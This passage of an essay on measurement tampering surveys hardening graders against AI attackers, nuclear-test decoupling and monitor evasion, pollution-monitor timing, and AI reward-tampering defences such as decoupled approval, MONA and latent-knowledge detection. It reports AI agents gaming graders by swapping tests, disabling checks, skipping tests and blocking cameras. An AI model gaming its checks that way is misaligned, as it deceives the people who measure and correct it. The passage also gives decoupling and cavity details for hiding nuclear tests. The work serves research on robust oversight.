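Isolation alone defeated most of the published exploits and more than half of the unaided attacks. Fifteen rounds of repair without isolation stopped far fewer of the published exploits. But isolation barely hindered an attacker that could read the grader, because it nearly always found another way in. Against that attacker, isolation gained 3 percentage points, repair gained 6, and the two together gained 36. In the three-effort city, too, a better measure was of no use until the channel was secure.

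In one case from the same experiment, where the task was to fix a bug in an astronomy library, the attacker replaced each blocked attack with another. After isolation, it could still include its own tests among the submitted files and have them replace the real ones. The repairer stopped accepting those files, and the attacker disabled a comparison routine that the grader had borrowed from a shared library. The repairer wrote a separate routine, which the attacker overwrote. Later attacks made up answers for the particular test cases, skipped tests, or ended the run early. Most of these still interfered with the checking, so the 96.1% in the table does not measure gaming alone. The first isolated grader was far from tamper-proof. After the last repair, Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on this task, even though it could read the grader.

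Across all the tasks, later repairs helped less than earlier ones. Two rounds lowered the success rate of attackers that could read the grader from 96.1% to 76.8%, while the last five lowered it only from 67.0% to 63.1%. Repairs can also make graders reject correct work, the same fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench's tests. When Zeng and colleagues left out the checks that protected honest solutions, attacks succeeded slightly less often (57.5%), but honest attempts succeeded only 71.2% of the time.

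It is unclear which column of the table best predicts what would happen in training. An agent in training might never see the grader's code, which makes the lower figures relevant. But it would also get many attempts at similar tasks and could learn what passes without reading the code. And it would not be told to cheat, so it might respond to a blocked exploit by doing the work, as Claude Opus 4.8 apparently did when Cursor sealed the version histories. The attack success rates also depend on an AI judge that separated hacks from honest solutions, so they omit any hack the judge mistook for an honest solution. None of these hardening experiments trained a model on the secured grader. Zeng and colleagues leave that for future work, along with measuring its effect on reward hacking and task performance.

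## What narrows the gap that remains

Even the repaired graders let some attacks through, but a principal may not need a measurement that nobody can game. It may be enough that a false reading costs more than the real result, since an optimizer that compares the two will then do the real work. This requires a secure channel. As long as a city can type a 70 into a database, a false 70 costs almost nothing, far less than honest work. Once the city can't forge readings, it has to change something physical to get a false 70, which costs money and tends to leave traces.

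Nuclear test monitoring is a hard case for this reply, because a government that wants to hide a test has a strong motive, a large budget and its own territory to work in.

### A correct record of a muffled explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear test explosions. It has not entered into force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, as well as stations that detect sound in the air and oceans or sample the air for radioactive material. Host countries support 120 of the seismic stations themselves, so a country could be responsible for a station that might record its own test. According to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the network uses authentication, encryption, intrusion detectors and a dedicated communications system to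 guard against tampering. Any member state can also keep its own copy of the data.

Here the goal G is a world without nuclear tests, the measured state M is the shaking of the ground at each station, and the report R is the record that reaches the CTBTO in Vienna. A country that can't alter the record can still try to reduce the shaking that a test causes.

A normal underground explosion melts and permanently deforms the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the same device goes off in a large, deep, air-filled cavity, most of its energy raises the air pressure instead. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back without lasting damage, and the waves are much weaker. Seismologists call this decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times weaker the waves become. The waves never vanish, and a still larger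 cavity would not weaken them further.

The United States tried this on 3 December 1966. *Project Sterling. Project manager's report* describes the test as the first decoupled underground nuclear detonation. The device had a yield of 380 tons of TNT and was detonated in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity about 17 metres in radius left by a 5.3-kiloton explosion two years earlier. The decoupling factor was about 72, so a station with a perfect signature would have correctly recorded waves resembling those from a normal explosion of about 5 tons.

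Sterling became the basis for a common claim that a country could escape notice by making a 70-kiloton test look like a 1-kiloton test. The National Research Council rejects both parts of the claim, because nobody could fully decouple 70 kilotons and the network could be relied on to detect 1 kiloton. Concealment worked much less well in the only larger test of the idea, in 1976, when the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small for that yield, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

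| | Sterling, 1966 | Azgir, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.38 kilotons | 8 to 10 kilotons |
| Average radius of the cavity | 17 m | 37 m |
| Decoupling factor from computer models | 125 (before the test) | 50 to 65 (models later fitted to Sterling) |
| Decoupling factor observed | 72 | 12 to 15 |

The models' predictions were too optimistic both times, and a country planning a secret test would have to rely on similar models. It would also have to be sure of the yield. In salt, the decoupling factor falls steeply once the pressure on the cavity wall exceeds the pressure from the weight of the rock above, so a larger explosion than planned could be detected.

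Decoupling also works less well at high frequencies. An explosion's waves are about equally strong at all frequencies up to a certain point, called the corner frequency, and weaken above it. A decoupled explosion has a higher corner frequency than a normal one of the same yield, so the difference between them shrinks as the frequency rises. For 10 kilotons, the calculated decoupling factor is about 70 at low frequencies but only about 15 at 10 cycles per second. The first analysis of Sterling put its corner frequency at a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* finds that this analysis did not account properly for noise, and that the corrected result agrees almost perfectly with the theory. High-frequency waves fade with distance, but stations within about 1,600 km, including those near the Chinese test site, often pick them up.

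### What a tester would have to hide

To fully decouple a 5-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of 900 metres, a country needs a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, with a volume of about 200,000 cubic metres. The cheapest way to make one is to dissolve the salt, which takes about 1.4 million cubic metres of fresh water, seven times the cavity's volume. The country then has to dispose of the brine undetected and pump the cavity dry, and the cavity may collapse.

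Using old cavities from past explosions would avoid this trouble, but the locations of all the useful ones are known. The eight Soviet cavities big enough to fully decouple at least 1 kiloton are in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, which Russia has not controlled since the Soviet Union broke up. Earthquakes are very rare there, so any tremor would attract attention.

Most test sites, including China's at Lop Nor, have no thick salt, so an evader there would have to use hard rock. Hard rock costs more to dig, the spoil is harder to hide, and radioactive gas can escape through cracks. Chemical explosions in hard rock have reached decoupling factors of only about 20 to 40. The National Research Council suggests that a cautious evader should count on a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and stay below half a kiloton.

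Leaking gas can reveal a test even when its seismic waves are weakened. Decoupling may make leaks more likely, because the explosion doesn't melt the rock around it. The National Research Council finds that stations outside the test site may be able to detect xenon from at least half of tests near 1 kiloton or above. If each test independently had a 50% chance of leaking detectable gas, a series of four would have only about a 6% chance of staying hidden. Gas detection is far from certain, though. Instruments found xenon after North Korea's test in 2006 but reported none after its larger one in 2009.

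A country could also hide a test among the blasts at a working mine. But mining companies usually split a large blast into many small charges and fire them in sequence, which produces much weaker waves than a single explosion of the same total size. The country would need an unusual mine that fires large charges all at once, or would have to keep the test small.

Experts have disagreed about decoupling for decades, though they generally accept that it is impractical above 10 kilotons. A 2002 National Research Council report concluded that no country could confidently hide a test above 1 or 2 kilotons, and the 2012 report found that better monitoring had since made evasion harder. These assessments are old, but they support the reply that securing the channel makes cheating harder. A country could have hidden a test of any size from the seismic record by editing a file if the channel were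 open, but with a secured channel it has to use a small bomb, set it off in a mine, and be very lucky.

The National Research Council notes that nobody can rule out very low-yield tests at Lop Nor in China or Novaya Zemlya in Russia without access to those sites. But it also repeats the 2002 judgement that secret low-yield tests would add little to the threat that Russia and China already pose. If that is right, the remaining gap may be of little use to whoever exploits it.

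### The tremor of June 2020

A recent dispute illustrates the remaining gap. On 22 June 2020, a station in Kazakhstan recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor from Lop Nor, about 450 miles away. In February 2026, a US official, Christopher Yeaw, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart* reports that another official, Thomas DiNanno, claimed China had used decoupling to hide it. China calls the accusation groundless.

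The people in these accounts disagree about what caused the shaking, though nobody disputes that the record is authentic. Explosions are good at producing waves that push and pull the ground along their direction of travel, while earthquakes are better at producing waves that shear it sideways. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the ratio of the two wave types was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he thought a natural cause was still possible. The CTBTO said it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

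Even if the tremor was an explosion, its size is uncertain. For small explosions in that region, the National Research Council's formulas give

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A magnitude of 2.75 then corresponds to an explosion of about 20 tons in solid rock. In a cavity, the same magnitude would correspond to 200 to 400 tons with a decoupling factor of 10 to 20, and about 800 tons with a factor of 40. The same authentic reading could therefore come from an earthquake, a tiny explosion, or a cavity test large enough to be of military interest.

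An on-site inspection could help distinguish these cases. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres for radioactive gas, aftershocks, disturbed ground and traces of drilling. The host could close off a total of up to 50 square kilometres, though inspectors might infer from its choices where to look. The National Research Council thinks an unhindered inspection would probably find evidence of any test above about 0.1 kilotons if the inspectors knew roughly where to search. They might therefore find a 300-ton test in a cavity but miss a 20-ton test in solid rock. They would also need to arrive in time, since gas from a 1-kiloton explosion probably remains detectable for about 150 days. Before they could go, 30 of the 51 members of the CTBTO's executive council would have to approve the inspection.

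Better knowledge of how decoupled explosions look would also narrow the gap. On 30 September 2026, the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (The Straits Times, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the kind of testing that China allegedly conducts. Such work helps analysts infer G from M without changing the channel.

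### When more sensors help

The test ban suggests a general condition. Suppose the central government pays the city only if all of its n monitors show clean air. Misleading one monitor costs the city c, and cleaning the whole city costs C. Gaming then stops paying when

nc > C

If c is 4 and C is 30, gaming seven monitors costs a city 28, slightly less than the 30 it would spend on honest work, but gaming eight costs 32, so honest work is cheaper. The government must also pay more than 30, or the city will neither game the monitors nor do the honest work. For a country considering a nuclear test, C is the value it would give up by not testing, and the cost of gaming includes the risk of getting caught.

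The condition assumes secured channels. If the city could alter all eight records with one stolen key, the number of monitors wouldn't matter.

It also assumes that each monitor needs a separate deception. Suppose the factories can switch, at a total cost of 10, to a fuel whose fumes this type of monitor doesn't detect. Then the city pays either nc or 10, whichever is less. Once there are three monitors, it switches the fuel, and adding more of the same type achieves nothing. A cavity works like the fuel, because it muffles an explosion at its source, which weakens the signal at every seismic station at once. An instrument that samples xenon needs a separate deception, because the cavity doesn't reduce the xenon. So n should count the separate deceptions that an optimizer needs, which may be far fewer than the instruments.

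When the government pays for the average reading, extra monitors help gradually. If the sealed city keeps its original costs but has ten monitors, each needing its own local cleaning, a unit of effort beside one monitor adds 0.2 to the average instead of 2. The attainable share of the ideal surplus, the squared cosine used earlier, rises from 29% to about 94%. To get this improvement, the government doesn't have to list every way to influence a monitor, but it does have to place the monitors far enough apart.

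### Clean air every sixth day

A principal can also make gaming harder by hiding when it will measure. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studies the effects of a published schedule. Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measure airborne particles only every sixth day, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. Counties whose readings exceed the national standard face costly restrictions on their factories and can lose federal highway money.

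Zou used daily satellite data to compare pollution on days with and without scheduled monitoring from 2001 to 2013. Particle pollution around the sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the standard, and almost disappeared when its air had recently been good. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared when a monitor that ran every sixth day was retired. Cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

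The satellite measures a whole column of air at about 10:30 in the morning, so it may miss some of what happened at ground level. But weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle, and little else does, so deliberate timing is the most plausible explanation. Zou's evidence also suggests that polluters cut emissions on monitored days instead of moving them to other days. The readings on those days were accurate, but they made the unmonitored days look cleaner than they were.

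A city that knows the monitoring dates can get a perfect record by cleaning its air on about 61 days a year. If the dates were secret and random, 61 days of cleaning would cover only about ten of the monitored days on average. Timing would no longer let the city improve its record more than its air, but closing the streets around the monitor all year still would. Secret dates also work only if the channel is tamper-proof, since a city that could replace a bad day's record would not need to guess the date.

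Measuring every day avoids the problem of secrecy but costs more. According to agency figures from 1993, a site cost roughly $21,000 a year on the six-day schedule and $41,000 with daily measurement. For the 600 or so six-day sites, the difference is about $12 million a year, compared with $48 million for the whole network.

### Rewarding an AI agent for what it believes

Developers of an AI system, unlike governments dealing with cities, can change how the optimizer responds to its measurements. The agent with the taped lens collected fake diamonds because its reward depended on what its camera showed. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend instead on the agent's own model of the world. An agent that deliberately filled its view with fakes would then earn nothing for them, because its model would show that the real diamond hadn't moved.

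Everitt and colleagues use their causal diagrams to explain the incentive. If an observation can affect the reward only through the agent's later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative about something else. For example, the agent would have a reason to clean a camera's lens but not to tape pictures to it. They regard such designs as robust however capable the agent becomes, but point out that Hibbard had shown only in specific cases how his proposal works. The result concerns incentives in a model, so developers would still have to build an agent that fits it.

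Basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about diamonds requires those beliefs to be accurate, and it requires a way to find the part of the agent's world model that represents diamonds. Nobody has a reliable way to find that part for a complex goal in a large neural network. It also matters which beliefs the reward depends on. Suppose a city government worked like this agent and its reward depended on what it believed about the air at the inlet. Closing the streets near the inlet would earn as much reward as before, because the government would correctly believe that the air there was clean. If the reward depended on its beliefs about the whole city's air, the closure would gain almost nothing.

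The agent would have no reason to corrupt its own sensors, though they might still need protection from other people. The program that turns beliefs into reward also needs protection, unless the agent has no reason to change it. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. In one of their solutions, the agent uses its current reward function to judge all its plans, including any plan to rewrite that function.

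### Asking about an action the agent did not take

Another approach is to accept that the agent may corrupt its feedback. Everitt and colleagues refer to earlier work on corrupt-reward models, in which the reward an agent observes can differ from the true one. An agent that learns about an action only by taking it can't tell an excellent action from one that corrupts the feedback.

Decoupled approval separates the action the agent takes from the action it asks the overseer about. The agent picks the two independently. Suppose it can clean or tamper, and chooses each half the time. The overseer gives 1 for cleaning and 0 for tampering, but whenever the agent tampers, every answer comes out as 10. With ordinary feedback, tampering earns 10 and cleaning earns 1. With decoupled feedback, the average answer about cleaning is 5.5, because half the answers are 10 and half are 1. The average answer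 about tampering is 5. Tampering changes half of the answers about each action to 10, but the unaltered half are higher for cleaning, so the agent learns to clean.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval in 2020 and tested it in REALab, a simulated world that stores the feedback in objects the agent can move. Ordinary agents learned to interfere with the objects, while agents trained with this method learned the intended task.

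This method is one of the few that can work without a secured channel, but it assumes that the corruption doesn't depend on the question. Suppose tampering turned every answer about tampering into 10 and every answer about cleaning into 0. Tampering would then average 5 and cleaning 0.5. Even with honest answers, the agent learns only what the overseer approves of. If she sincerely believes that closing two streets cleans the whole city, the agent will learn to close them.

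### Short-sighted training, far-sighted approval

Some ways of misleading a sensor take several steps, and the early steps bring no reward on their own. An agent might first block a camera and only later do what the camera would have recorded. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the early step credit for the later reward. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes that credit by training the agent on each step's immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the step is likely to be in the long run.

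In one experiment with MONA, an agent pushed boxes into a hole in a small grid while a camera watched. The overseers wanted only one box in the hole, but further boxes earned more reward. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera's view with one box so that it could push in others. The MONA agent pushed in only one. Blocking the view left the camera intact, so a signature on its images would not have revealed the obstruction.

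MONA relies on an overseer who can recognise a promising step before seeing how it turns out. If she can't, the agent may miss good plans that she doesn't understand. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that work in a single step, such as including a persuasive falsehood in an answer. An agent that could alter its own score in one step would still have a reason to do so, so MONA needs a secured channel more than decoupled approval does.

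### Looking for a different cause of the same reading

Developers could instead try to use an AI model's internals to detect whether a good reading is genuine. In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues created four text-based datasets to test this. Each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In a trusted subset, nobody has tampered with the measurements. In the rest, all the measurements may be positive either because the outcome occurred or because something interfered with them. A detector has to tell these two cases apart using a model that predicts the measurements well. The methods they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but were well short of perfect.

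The problem stems from what the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, called eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. The main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The camera would show a diamond whether the real one was there or a thief had put a picture in front of the lens. The AI may have the information to distinguish these cases, and the question is how to train it to report which is true even when we can't check.

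One hope is that the model's internal processing differs depending on why it predicts a diamond on the screen. In trusted cases, it predicts one because it represents a diamond in the vault. If it makes the same prediction because of a picture, a detector might flag the reason as unusual without understanding it. The detector would need trusted examples from a time when nobody was tampering, but it wouldn't need a secured channel during use, because a forged image would also have an unusual cause.

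The Alignment Research Center has asked whether tampering always works by a mechanism that a detector could efficiently distinguish from the normal one, and nobody has shown that it does. The city's traffic ban looks like a difficult case. The monitor reads high on the day of the ban because the nearby streets are quiet, which is also part of why it reads high on ordinary Sundays. The trusted examples would include many such Sundays, so a detector looking for an unusual cause might find nothing.
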